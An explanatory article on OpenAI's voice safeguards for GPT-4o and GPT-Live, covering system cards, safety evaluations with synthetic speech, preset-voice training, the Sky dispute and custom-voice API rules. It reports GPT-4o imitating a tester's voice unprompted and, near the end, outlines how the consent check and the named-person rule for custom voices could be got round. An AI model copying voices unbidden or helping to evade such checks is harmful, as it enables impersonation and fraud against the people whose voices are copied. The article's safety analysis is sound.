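# Safety training and filters for GPT-4o's voice: what OpenAI disclosed

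## GPT-4o's voice mode and the kinds of safeguard around it

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released in May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni". The model accepts any mix of text, audio, images and video, and produces text, audio and images. From mid-2024 people could hold spoken conversations with it through ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Speech brought risks that a text chatbot does not have, such as copying a real person's voice or recognising who is speaking. OpenAI's main public account of what it did about such risks is the *GPT-4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024.

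### From three models to one

ChatGPT could talk before GPT-4o existed. Its original Voice Mode, which Engadget's *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations* dates to 2023, chained three models together. A simple model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer, and another simple model read the answer aloud. OpenAI's announcement *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) put the average delay at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4 received only the words, without the tone of voice, the background noise or any sign of a second speaker. It also couldn't laugh, sing or sound sad, because it could only output text.

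GPT-4o replaced the chain with a single neural network, which OpenAI trained "end-to-end" across text, vision and audio. It is a speech-to-speech model, meaning that the same network handles the incoming sound and generates the outgoing sound, with no separate program to transcribe the question or read out the answer. The network is also autoregressive, so it builds its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including the user's speech. It can respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and takes 320 on average, which is roughly how quickly people answer each other.

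The old chain was convenient for safety because both the user's speech and the model's answer passed through text. A text classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as "violent" or "harmless") could check the transcript and the answer, which together contained everything the language model received and produced. The read-aloud program spoke in the voice OpenAI had given it, and anything the user said could reach it only as words to read.

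GPT-4o removes both conveniences. The model takes in the voice itself, including accent, tone and anything else that might reveal the speaker's identity. If a user plays a recording and asks who is talking or where the person comes from, the model has evidence for an answer, which GPT-4 had only if the words gave the speaker away. GPT-4o also generates the sound of its own speech, so in principle it can produce any voice. During testing, OpenAI observed rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice without being asked.

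Text classifiers still work on such a model, but a program first has to transcribe the audio, and the transcript leaves out most of what is new about speech. A sentence produces the same text whether it is spoken in an approved voice or a stranger's, and so does a threat whether it is serious or a joke. OpenAI acknowledges that generated audio can contain things that text does not capture, such as sound effects or a voice the model should not be using. The transcript can also get the words wrong. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* warns users that the transcript in their chat history may differ from what they or ChatGPT said, especially when people talk over each other or the room is noisy. The safety filters may use a different transcript, but any transcriber has to cope with the same noise.

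Advanced Voice Mode is also less private than the chained system, which remains in ChatGPT as Standard voice. OpenAI stores audio clips from Advanced Voice Mode alongside the transcript for 30 days, whereas it deletes Standard voice recordings after transcription unless the user has chosen to share them for training.

### Release, replacement and present status

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and released text and image input with text output the same day. It held back audio, citing "a variety of novel risks", and said it still had work to do on infrastructure, usability and safety. It promised paying subscribers an early version of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks", with a small set of preset voices, and said a system card would follow.

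The wait lasted two and a half months rather than weeks. In the meantime OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's existing voices, after listeners compared it to the actress Scarlett Johansson. Posts collected by Digital Trends show the first users trying Advanced Voice Mode on 30 July 2024. The system card appeared nine days later, when, according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024), only a few alpha testers had access. Plus and Team subscribers got the feature in late September, and on 1 October OpenAI introduced the Realtime API, which let outside developers build their own voice products.

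So OpenAI published the card, its full safety report, before most people could speak with the model, but anyone with a ChatGPT account had already been able to type to GPT-4o for 87 days.

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default with GPT-Live, a family of voice models that can listen and speak at once. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), Advanced Voice Mode waited for the user to stop speaking. It used silence to detect this, so a pause for thought or a burst of background noise could make it speak at the wrong moment. In an engineering post, OpenAI calls GPT-Live its third-generation voice system and says that it removes the separate turn detector from the audio path. The model processes incoming sound while it produces its own, and many times a second it determines whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool.

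GPT-Live also passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to another model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that GPT-Live-1, the larger version, scored 84.2 percent on a test of expert-level science questions, compared with 45.3 percent for Advanced Voice Mode.

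When the user and the model take turns, a safety filter can inspect a finished request before the model starts to answer. A conversation without turns has no such pause, so the safeguards described in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) check both the user's and the model's speech during the conversation.

GPT-4o and Advanced Voice Mode are both still available in reduced form. OpenAI removed the text version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, which developers use to connect their own software to OpenAI's models. The removal did not affect voice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT's voice feature ran on a similar base model but was "ultimately a different model" from the one being retired.

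Advanced Voice Mode therefore outlasted the model whose name it shared, though probably not by much. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI still listed three choices in ChatGPT's voice settings, one from each generation: Live, Advanced and Standard. It plans to withdraw Advanced and Standard on 11 December and move their remaining users to Live. However, TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Is Retiring Two Voice Modes Dec. 11* (2026) reports that Advanced will continue to power live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live does not yet support, and that OpenAI has given no date for a replacement. The December date could conceivably slip. OpenAI set out to retire Standard voice in 2025 but reversed that decision in September, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*.

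OpenAI released GPT-Live to developers through the API on 10 September 2026, announcing it in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026). Its *ChatGPT release notes* list an updated version, GPT-Live-1.1, from 15 October.

The figures in the GPT-4o card describe the system as it was in August 2024, not the Advanced option that users could still select in November 2026. OpenAI kept updating the models behind Advanced Voice Mode after launch. When it compared them with GPT-Live in 2026, it used the latest versions and noted that the results may differ from those it originally published.

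### What a system card is, and where safeguards act

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's risks, safeguards and safety tests at release. OpenAI describes the one for GPT-4o as "an end-to-end safety assessment" and says it is consistent with voluntary commitments the company had made to the White House. OpenAI wrote the card itself and decided which tests to report, although the card includes some third-party assessments.

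In part of the card, OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework, a policy for grading models on their potential for severe harm. Under the version then in force, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. GPT-4o scored low on three of the four categories (cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) and borderline medium on the fourth, persuasion. OpenAI concluded that voice did not meaningfully raise these risks. It covers voice copying and speaker recognition, which fall outside the four categories, in a separate part of the card.

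In that part of the system card, OpenAI distinguishes model-level safeguards from system-level ones. Readers need this distinction to understand most of what the card discloses.

The main safeguard within the model itself is post-training. During pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text, images and sound. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. OpenAI shows the model examples of desired responses, called ideal completions, and adjusts the network towards them. This changes the model's weights, the numbers in the network that determine what it does, so any copy of the weights keeps the learned tendency to refuse certain requests.

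OpenAI also filters the pre-training data. For example, it removes explicit sexual material from the image data and tries to reduce personal information. But OpenAI says that most effective testing and mitigation happens after pre-training, because filtering data cannot deal with harms that depend on context. That seems right for speech, since filtering training data could not teach a model to name the speaker of a famous quotation but refuse to identify a stranger from their voice.

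A system-level safeguard operates outside the model, without changing its weights. Four kinds matter here, and a harmless request can show where each would come into play. Suppose a parent opens ChatGPT and says, "Tell my son a pirate story, and give the captain a gruff voice."

| Safeguard | What it is | Where it acts on the pirate story |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | A change to the model's own weights | Shapes how bloody the story gets, and whether "gruff" means a change of tone or a different person's voice |
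| Filter on input | A separate program that checks what the user says | Checks the parent's request and can block an answer to it |
| Filter on output | A separate program that checks what the model generates | Checks the story as the model produces it and can stop it partway |
| Instruction to the model | Guidance that OpenAI places ahead of the conversation, in the "system message" | Reaches the model before the parent speaks, for example with a direction to keep spoken answers short |
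| Product restriction | A limit on what the app offers, and to whom | Gives the parent a fixed menu of voices and no button for adding another |

These safeguards fail in different ways. Post-training makes a good response more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a user may find a phrasing that gets around it. An input filter examines only the request, so it will pass an innocent question that happens to draw a bad answer. An output filter can catch the bad answer whatever prompted it, but speech plays while the model is still generating it, so the child may hear the start of a sentence before the filter cuts it off. A false alarm also ends a harmless story. OpenAI can rewrite an instruction without retraining the model, but the instruction works only as well as the model follows it. A product restriction is the firmest safeguard because users can't get a missing feature by rewording a request,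 but it applies only within that product.

The system card's conclusions are limited in scope. OpenAI calls its list of risks "illustrative, and non-exhaustive" and says it focuses on the experience in the ChatGPT interface. In the final round of external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, testers also used ChatGPT, through Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app. Red teaming of the API was still under way when OpenAI published the card.

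Developers who build on the API get the model with its post-training intact. They do not automatically get ChatGPT's menu of voices or the instructions that OpenAI writes for its own app, and whether each filter runs there has to be checked separately. A good result in ChatGPT, where every layer is in place, is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another developer's product. OpenAI introduced the Realtime API less than eight weeks after it published the card.

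## How OpenAI measured the safety of speech

When OpenAI began work on GPT-4o's voice, it already had safety tests written for text-based models. It used a text-to-speech system to convert these tests to audio. Several of the voice results in the system card come from this method, and their value depends on how closely a machine reading out a prompt resembles a person making a request.

### From a written prompt to a scored transcript

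Suppose an old text test includes the question "How do I get into my neighbour's car without a key?" To turn it into a test of speech, OpenAI would go through five steps:

1. Take the written prompt from the existing test.
2. Convert it to audio with a text-to-speech program. OpenAI names Voice Engine, its own speech generator, which can copy a voice from a short sample.
3. Play the audio to GPT-4o, which answers in speech.
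4. Transcribe the answer.
5. Run the transcript through the classifier that scores answers to the written test.

For harmful content, the last step scores the model on how often it avoids unsafe answers and how often it answers harmless requests instead of refusing them. OpenAI needs both scores because a model could avoid every unsafe answer by refusing every question.

The method costs little to run, and it lets OpenAI compare a model's written and spoken answers to the same question. Other developers also grade speech through transcripts. In *MiMo-Audio* (2025), for example, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the spoken answers and GPT-4o-mini grades the text.

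OpenAI uses auxiliary classifiers, separate programs that examine the audio, when the sound itself matters. Its main example is voice copying, where a classifier checks whether the generated voice matches the preset one. OpenAI suggests using such classifiers alongside the transcript scores, so an answer with an acceptable transcript can still fail because of its voice.

OpenAI also varied the simulated user's voice. Voice Engine read the prompts in three of OpenAI's system voices and in 27 English voices sampled from people in a wide range of countries, while GPT-4o always answered in the preset voice "Shimmer". Overall, OpenAI found no difference in safety behaviour between the user voices. This is some reassurance about accents, but all the user voices were synthetic. *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of voice agents, also simulated accents with synthetic speech, and it calls its accent findings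 "indicative rather than definitive". The same caution seems right for OpenAI's result.

### From testers' discoveries to tests

Text tests converted to speech cover only risks already identified for text. To find risks specific to speech, OpenAI relied on more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Ten of them began with single exchanges on an early version. In the final phase, 65 testers held real-time conversations with near-final versions.

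In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) credit external red teaming with uncovering GPT-4o's unprompted imitations of the user's voice. They also describe how OpenAI turns such findings into tests. Testers record the prompt, the response, the type of problem, its severity and how they judged that severity. OpenAI can then use a small set of handwritten prompts to generate many more automatically.

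People or automatic graders marked GPT-4o's answers. OpenAI sometimes reused the testers' material with a variety of voices, and in some cases used the findings to generate "targeted" synthetic data, apparently for training.

If the tests and the training data grew out of the same discoveries, the scores may be inflated because the model trained on prompts similar to those in the tests. The usual precaution is to keep some prompts out of training, but OpenAI does not say whether it did so.

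### How well synthetic speech stands in for people

OpenAI acknowledges several weaknesses in its method. Text-to-speech programs struggle with equations, code and anything that depends on layout, so OpenAI avoided such tasks or reworked the prompts. When GPT-4o gets something wrong, the program that read the question aloud may have caused the error. Synthetic prompts may also miss intonation, emotional tone, background noise and cross-talk, all of which could change how the model behaves with real users.

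OpenAI saw GPT-4o's safety weaken when the incoming audio was poor or contained noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking. It calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no figures. Synthetic prompts tend to leave out these conditions, so the published scores may well somewhat overstate the model's safety.

Later research gives a better idea of the gap, although little of it concerns safety. The most direct comparison is in *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI. The researchers took 385 conversations that people had recorded, transcribed the users' speech and had a speech generator read it back. When GPT-4o's audio model answered in speech, it passed 24.4 percent of the tasks with the human recordings and 23.6 percent with the synthetic ones, a difference of three conversations.

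That result seems to give OpenAI's method only limited support, because Gosai and colleagues tested skills such as memory and following instructions, and left out conversations that contained interruptions or depended on background sound. Some models' scores also changed more between human and synthetic speech. When it answered in text, GPT Realtime, another OpenAI voice model, scored 24.2 percent with human recordings and 29.4 percent with synthetic ones. It scored lower than GPT-4o's audio model on the human recordings but higher on the synthetic ones.

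Two smaller studies found close agreement between results with synthetic and human voices. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tests whether audio models give in to a user's mistaken claims. Three people read out 100 maths questions, and the audio version of GPT-4o mini had a baseline score of 95.0 with the synthetic voice and averaged 95.7 with the human ones. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) is closer to safety because it tests how well speech models protect privacy in conversation. Eighteen volunteers recorded 586 utterances from its scripts, and the models that led on synthetic speech also led on the recordings.

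Speech recognition shows much larger gaps between synthetic and real speech. In *Back to Basics* (2026), Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7 percent on synthetic child speech and 21.7 percent on real children speaking the same words. A safeguard that works from a transcript may therefore receive a garbled version of a child's request. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026), the same recogniser got 28.9 percent of words wrong in real Nigerian-accented speech and 17.1 percent in synthetic speech with the same accent, but different sentences may explain part of that gap.

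Real recordings can be easier for models than synthetic ones. In *SCENEBench* (2026), models correctly identified background sounds in 13.6 percent of synthetic clips and 45.0 percent of human-recorded ones, partly because the sounds in the human-recorded clips often played for only part of the recording.

Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, tried to find out what synthetic speech lacks. They made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and asked how many randomly chosen real recordings would give an equally good estimate of a speech recogniser's error rate. The copies made with one engine's stock voices were worth about nine real recordings. The best copies, which used a clone of each speaker's voice and added the noise and sound quality of the original recording, were worth 122 (95 percent confidence interval 49 to 239).

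Tuncer and colleagues also found that a good voice clone helps identify which sentences are hard, while recording conditions mostly affect how hard they are. The engine that best identified the difficult sentences still understated the error rate by about ten percentage points. OpenAI's use of 27 sampled voices roughly corresponds to the cloning step, but OpenAI describes nothing comparable to matching the noise and microphone.

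Together, these studies suggest that tests with synthetic speech are better at distinguishing a clearly stronger model from a weaker one than at predicting how often either will fail in real use. OpenAI's method is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of GPT-4o than for measuring how safe one version is. Even those comparisons apply to clean audio, and an improvement could be smaller in a noisy kitchen.

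### The missing numbers

None of the system card's tables of voice safety results gives the number of prompts or a margin of error. OpenAI could evidently have supplied such figures, because the same document reports 172 hacking tasks, more than 3,800 survey participants and the number of questions behind each score in five African languages.

The omission makes some results hard to interpret. GPT-4o's score on requests about who is speaking that it should answer, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, rose from 0.70 to 0.83 between two versions. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for that gain would be about 1 to 25 percentage points with 100 prompts, and about 9 to 17 with 1,000. The model probably improved in either case, but the smaller test could not show whether the improvement was trivial or very large.

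OpenAI did not publish the safety prompts either, so outsiders can't rerun the tests or judge how difficult they were. It has decent reasons to withhold them, because a public list would help people looking for ways around the safeguards and could end up in the training data of later models. Publishing only the number of prompts would not create either problem.

### "Early" against "deployed"

That gain comes from a comparison that OpenAI uses for speaker identification and for guesses about a speaker's traits. Its tables compare "GPT-4o-early" with "GPT-4o-deployed", and the deployed version scores higher on every line. This is evidence that something improved during development, but much weaker evidence of what caused the improvement, because OpenAI never defines the two labels beyond calling the early version "our initial model".

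"Early" could mean a model with no safety training or one with some. When asked to identify a stranger's voice, the early version behaved safely 83 percent of the time, a high starting point, perhaps because it had already learned to refuse or because it was bad at recognising people.

"Deployed" is just as unclear. It could mean the finished model alone or the whole product with its filters running. Filters are probably not the main reason for the improvement on these two risks, since post-training is the only safeguard OpenAI lists for them. But post-training could have raised the score through examples of refusing to name a speaker, or through general training that made the model better at understanding audio or following instructions. For instance, better recognition of famous quotations would raise the score on requests the model should answer without making it more careful about privacy.

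### A test that would separate training from filters

OpenAI could settle the question by running the same prompts through four versions of the system, with the safety training and the filters each switched on or off. The figures below are invented, and show how many unsafe answers each version might give to 100 harmful requests.

| | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety training | 40 | 12 |
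| With the safety training | 10 | 4 |

In this example, training alone prevents 30 unsafe answers and filters alone prevent 28. Together they prevent 36, not 58, because they mostly stop the same answers. After safety training, the filters prevent only six more. Comparing an early model with a deployed product would show that unsafe answers fell from 40 to 4, but not the separate effects of training and filters.

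To find out which training step mattered, OpenAI would need another comparison, between two copies of the model that differ only in that step. For example, it could train one copy on examples of refusing to identify speakers and give the other the same training without those examples. The test should also include harmless requests, to count over-refusals, and some recordings of real people in ordinary rooms. OpenAI would need to run every prompt more than once, because the model's answers can vary.

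The version without safety training is the hardest to build. Ahmad and colleagues describe giving testers models with none, some or all of the safeguards, so OpenAI does work with such versions. But they warn that models without post-training are harder to use and less helpful. Such a model might give fewer dangerous answers simply because it gives fewer useful ones. A fair test would keep the ordinary post-training and remove only the safety examples.

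OpenAI has since published parts of this kind of test for images in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator built into the same model. With only the filters active, the system avoided unsafe output on 95.5 percent of the red-team prompts. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised this to 97.1 percent, but the share of acceptable requests that the system fulfilled fell from 94.1 to 85.6 percent. A single score for the finished system would not have shown that the refusals improved safety slightly but increased over-refusal considerably.

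For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI measured how many unsafe images each layer of filters would catch on its own and how many more the prompt filter caught. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that in an adversarial test of the main model, 77.0 percent of attempts produced safe images, the filters blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent produced unsafe images that got through. It also marks which differences from the previous model are statistically significant, but still doesn't give the number of prompts.

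OpenAI used some of the same methods for its GPT-Live voice models. It ran tests on real users' recordings and had red teamers try the models without system-level filters, starting from a baseline with no safety training. It described the red teamers' findings in words but published no scores from those rounds.

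## Training the model to speak only in preset voices

GPT-4o can speak in the wrong voice because someone asks it to, or because it slips into that voice unprompted. OpenAI's example of a deliberate request is a user who uploads a clip of someone speaking and asks GPT-4o to talk in that person's voice. A fraudster could use the result to pose as a relative on the phone, or a propagandist could use it to fake a politician's statement. OpenAI considers these risks very similar to those of Voice Engine. GPT-4o arguably adds to them because it can also compose the words and answer questions in real time, while Voice Engine only reads out text that someone supplies.

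The model can accidentally switch from its assigned voice to another, such as the user's own, during a chat about dinner. Rules against impersonation don't help here, because the user has done nothing wrong.

OpenAI tried to limit GPT-4o to a short list of voices by training the model to keep to the voice it is given and restricting which voices anyone could select. It couldn't remove the model's ability to generate voices, which could also reproduce a stranger's voice, because Advanced Voice Mode needs that ability to produce ChatGPT's own voices.

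### The voice sample in the system message

The system message, which OpenAI places ahead of the conversation, can contain audio as well as written instructions. For GPT-4o, it includes a sample of the voice the model should use. OpenAI says that the ideal completions in all of its audio post-training data use that sample as their "base voice".

OpenAI has not published any of these training examples, but one would presumably work like this:

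1. The system message contains a short recording of a preset voice, such as the one called Cove.
2. A recording of a user follows, asking how long to boil an egg.
3. The ideal completion is a good answer to the question, spoken in Cove's voice.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce that answer, in that voice, after hearing the first two recordings.

Across many training examples, the answer always matches the voice sample in the system message, whoever is asking. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of users' voices so that it would work equally well for everyone. That variety should help the model keep to its preset voice too, because it gives it more practice at ignoring the user's voice when producing its own.

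OpenAI trained the model to use the preset voices in all of the audio data, which matters because every spoken example can teach the model which voice to use. Refusing to identify a speaker, by contrast, comes up only in examples about identifying speakers.

Exactly what the model learns is less clear. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it included "the selected voices as ideal completions". The model could have memorised those few voices, or it could have learned a general rule to copy whatever sample the system message contains. The two would look identical in ChatGPT, where the sample is always a preset. If someone used a stranger's voice as the sample, a model that had learned the rule would imitate it well, but one that had only memorised the presets might do so poorly.

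OpenAI's wording about the "base voice" suggests that the model learned at least some of the general rule. If so, the training teaches GPT-4o to copy the voice in the system message but not the one in the user's speech, rather than making it reluctant to copy voices at all. The protection then depends on who controls the system message, which in ChatGPT is OpenAI.

Learning from ideal completions also has a weakness. Each piece of GPT-4o's speech depends on the pieces before it, and in an ideal completion those earlier pieces are always in the right voice. If the model slips into another voice for half a second in a real conversation, it has to continue from a wrong start that the ideal completions never contain, so a brief slip could well turn into a long one. OpenAI does not say whether it also trained the model to recover from slips or to turn down direct requests such as "say that again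 in my voice".

The GPT-4o System Card also does not say how much the ideal completions vary within one voice. A storyteller can make a pirate captain gruff and a parrot shrill while remaining recognisably the same person. Without such variation, GPT-4o would have lost much of the expressiveness that OpenAI built it for, but too much variation would have made it hard to tell a character from a different speaker.

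OpenAI published neither a score for the training alone nor a comparison of how often the early and deployed models kept to their assigned voice. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the protection comes from training and how much from the separate detector that stops a wrong voice.

### What the menu can and cannot prevent

OpenAI allows the model to use only certain preselected voices. ChatGPT users choose one from a menu and can't add recordings to it.

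But the menu controls only which voice the model is supposed to use. Suppose a user picks Cove, holds the phone up to a video of a television presenter, and asks ChatGPT to read a shopping list in the presenter's voice. The model receives the presenter's voice along with the user's speech, even though the user hasn't uploaded a recording or selected a forbidden voice. Only the model's training can then keep it speaking as Cove, and if that fails, the detector has to cut it off.

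The training can't replace the menu of preset voices. If ChatGPT let users upload a new voice sample to the system message, even a perfectly trained model would probably follow it. The menu keeps users from supplying their own sample.

### Casting the voices, and the dispute over Sky

OpenAI chose its first preset voices before GPT-4o existed, for the chained Voice Mode of 2023. *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) describes a five-month process with independent casting directors. They wanted voices that were warm, natural, easy to trust and "timeless". The call for actors on 10 May 2023 drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. Applicants recorded themselves reading ChatGPT's answers on subjects such as mindfulness and travel plans.

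The casting team first listed 14 actors, then narrowed the list before presenting its favourites to OpenAI. The company selected five voices, named Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky, and flew the actors to San Francisco to record them in June and July. OpenAI released the voices in ChatGPT on 25 September 2023. It used some of the actors' later work in GPT-4o's new voice capabilities.

OpenAI says that it discussed the technology's risks and safeguards with the actors before they committed to the project, and that it pays them above top-of-market rates and will continue to do so for as long as it uses their voices. It keeps their names private. By OpenAI's account, then, the actors knew what their voices were for and agreed to it. Their consent answers the most obvious objection to a synthetic voice, that someone took it without asking, but it doesn't help a person who never took part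 and happens to sound like one of the actors.

The actress Scarlett Johansson, who voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*, said that this had happened to her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to her on 11 September 2023 about becoming a sixth voice for ChatGPT, and she declined a week later. On 10 May 2024 he contacted her team to ask whether she might reconsider. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o three days later.

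In a statement reported by Fortune (2024), Johansson said the voice in the demonstration was "so eerily similar to mine" that her closest friends could not tell the difference. OpenAI stopped using Sky on 19 May. OpenAI says it paused the voice out of respect for Johansson's concerns, but according to Fortune, she said the company agreed "reluctantly", after her lawyers had written to Altman to ask how it came up with the voice.

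Altman said that Sky's voice belonged to a different actress, whom OpenAI had cast before it approached Johansson, and that he had never intended a resemblance. *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a later Washington Post article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, supports much of this with documents, recordings and interviews with casting directors and the actress's agent. The Post listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*.

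The recordings are the strongest part of this evidence because they suggest that Sky's voice wasn't manipulated to sound more like Johansson's. The claim about what OpenAI mentioned to the actress is weaker, since it comes from an anonymous agent whose client had an obvious interest in the outcome. OpenAI could also have liked the actress's voice for its similarity to Johansson's without telling her. Its two approaches to Johansson show that it wanted her voice as well, but not that it chose Sky as a substitute. It seems unlikely that OpenAI copied Johansson's voice, though this doesn't settle whether Sky sounded too much like her.

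OpenAI's stated principle is that AI voices should not "deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice". This principle concerns intent, and OpenAI may have followed it, but Johansson's complaint was about the voice's effect on listeners.

GPT-4o's safeguards would not have helped with that complaint, because they compare the model's speech with the preset voice and can't show whether the preset itself resembles somebody else. If Sky had remained on the list, users could have selected it, the model would have kept to it, and the detector would not have flagged it.

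OpenAI could compare each new voice with recordings of well-known people before adding it, though its account of the casting mentions no such step. It would be hard to decide whose voices to include and how close is too close. A strict limit would also be unfair to actors who naturally sound like someone more famous. The actress behind Sky was using her own speaking voice, and it is hard to see why Johansson's fame should stop her from selling it. The case for withdrawing Sky is stronger because OpenAI had twice asked Johansson for her voice and was introducing a product that many people associated with *Her*, but a program that measures vocal similarity would not take those facts into account.

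### When GPT-4o answered in the user's own voice

Besides the problem with Sky, a voice OpenAI had approved, GPT-4o sometimes spoke in unapproved voices. In testing, for example, it imitated users without being prompted to. OpenAI published a clip in which GPT-4o is talking with a red teamer, suddenly says "No!" and continues in a voice much like the red teamer's.

The clip shows that a model with some training could still copy a voice from the conversation without being asked to, and without an uploaded sample or a special tool. OpenAI calls such cases rare but gives no count. It also does not say which version of the model produced the clip or how much voice training that version had received.

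OpenAI writes in the card that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model". It rates the remaining risk as minimal because the detector ends the conversation when the voice is wrong. That rating applies to the whole product, not to the model alone.

Hearing the model speak in their own voice may unsettle users, but it does little direct harm, since they are unlikely to be defrauded by hearing themselves. The slip is more worrying as evidence that the model can copy a voice from ordinary conversational audio. If the user played a recording of someone else, or a second person was in the room, the model could copy that person's voice in the same way.

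DailyAI described the imitation as erratic behaviour, but it may be less erratic than it sounds. OpenAI has not given a cause, and explanations from outside the company are conjecture. Two explanations fit what is publicly known about the model.

One possible explanation for GPT-4o speaking in the user's voice is that it continues past the end of its own turn. Before post-training, the model learned from audio that presumably included conversations, in which one person's reply usually leads to another remark from the first. A model that has learned to continue such recordings can produce the user's side as easily as its own, and would naturally do so in the user's voice. Post-training teaches it to stop at the end of its turn. If that training fails for a moment, the model may go on to the next speaker.

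The other possibility is that the model keeps track of the turns but copies the wrong voice. It could imitate at least two voices in the conversation, the sample in the system message and the user's. The sample may be short, while the amount of user speech grows as the conversation goes on.

Each of these explanations predicts different output. If the model had lost track of the turns, it would tend to say things the user might say next. If it had confused the voices, it would answer the user's question, but in the wrong voice. Researchers could check which pattern was more common in a large set of clips and their transcripts, but one clip isn't enough to tell. OpenAI has not said whether it did this analysis.

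### Preset voices after GPT-4o

ChatGPT still has a fixed set of voices. When GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the default in July 2026, OpenAI remastered the app's nine existing voices for the new model. It said GPT-Live uses predefined voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating a real person. Testers found that the model followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning by default, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-Live. OpenAI has not said whether it trained GPT-Live with a voice sample in the system message, as it did with GPT-4o.

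The list has grown since then. Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026) reports that the October GPT-Live-1.1 update added voices in several languages, including an English one called Bubbie, inspired by grandmothers. The available voices can vary by region and account. OpenAI still makes every addition, and ChatGPT users can only pick from the voices the app offers.

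Developers have more freedom. When OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 through the API on 10 September 2026, it gave them a wider range of ready-made voices and told those who wanted a custom voice to contact its sales team. OpenAI had already promoted custom voices for other speech models, as a way for companies to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice", and had limited those to eligible customers as well.

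A second route opened five weeks later. On 16 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, every API customer became able to create a voice for GPT-Live by describing it in words. menow.fr's *OpenAI permet de créer une voix d’IA à partir d’une simple description* notes that OpenAI did not announce this as a setting in ChatGPT. In its guide for developers, OpenAI sets very different conditions for the two routes.

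| | Voice from a recording | Voice from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Who may create one | Customers whom OpenAI accepts as eligible | Any API customer |
| What the developer supplies | A sample of up to 60 seconds | A written description |
| Consent | A spoken statement from the person in the sample | None |
| Main check or rule | The speaker in both recordings must match | The developer must not ask for an imitation of a named person |
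| Limit per organisation | 20 voices | 100 voices |
| Where it works | GPT-Live and several older speech services | GPT-Live only |

To copy a real voice, an approved developer needs two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic version. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The second recording is a sample of the voice. For GPT-Live, it needs only five seconds of actual speech, although OpenAI recommends a recording of 10 to 60 seconds. The service rejects the request if the speakers in the two recordings don't match.

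The fixed sentence makes casual theft much harder. A developer can find hours of a celebrity's speech online, but probably not a recording of the celebrity reading OpenAI's consent statement. Someone could still get around this by cloning the voice with another company's software, having the clone read the statement, and submitting a sample from the same clone. The speakers would match because the same clone produced both recordings. OpenAI's guide does not mention a check for synthetic speech, although the company may have one it prefers not to describe. OpenAI's screening of customers offers some protection, but the guide does not include the criteria.

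The statement also gives consent to OpenAI without specifying which developer will use the voice or what the developer will have it say. An actor who agreed to record a voice for a bank's helpline would need a separate contract to keep it out of a political advert. The checks also don't prevent the use of a voice that sounds like someone else's. The actress behind Sky could have read the sentence truthfully and supplied a matching sample, and Johansson would have had the same complaint.

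A voice made from a description raises the problem of resemblance more directly, because the developer can specify its accent, age, pitch, texture, pace and other qualities. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and allows only adult voices. menow.fr argues that people should not present the tool as a way to clone anyone's voice freely, which is fair, since the developer can't give it a recording to copy. But a developer could describe a famous voice without naming its owner, listen to the result and adjust the description. OpenAI's advice to change one quality at a time and compare the results is sensible, but it would also help a developer who was trying to imitate someone. A description is probably too crude to reproduce one person's voice exactly, but Johansson's objection to Sky didn't depend on its being an exact copy.

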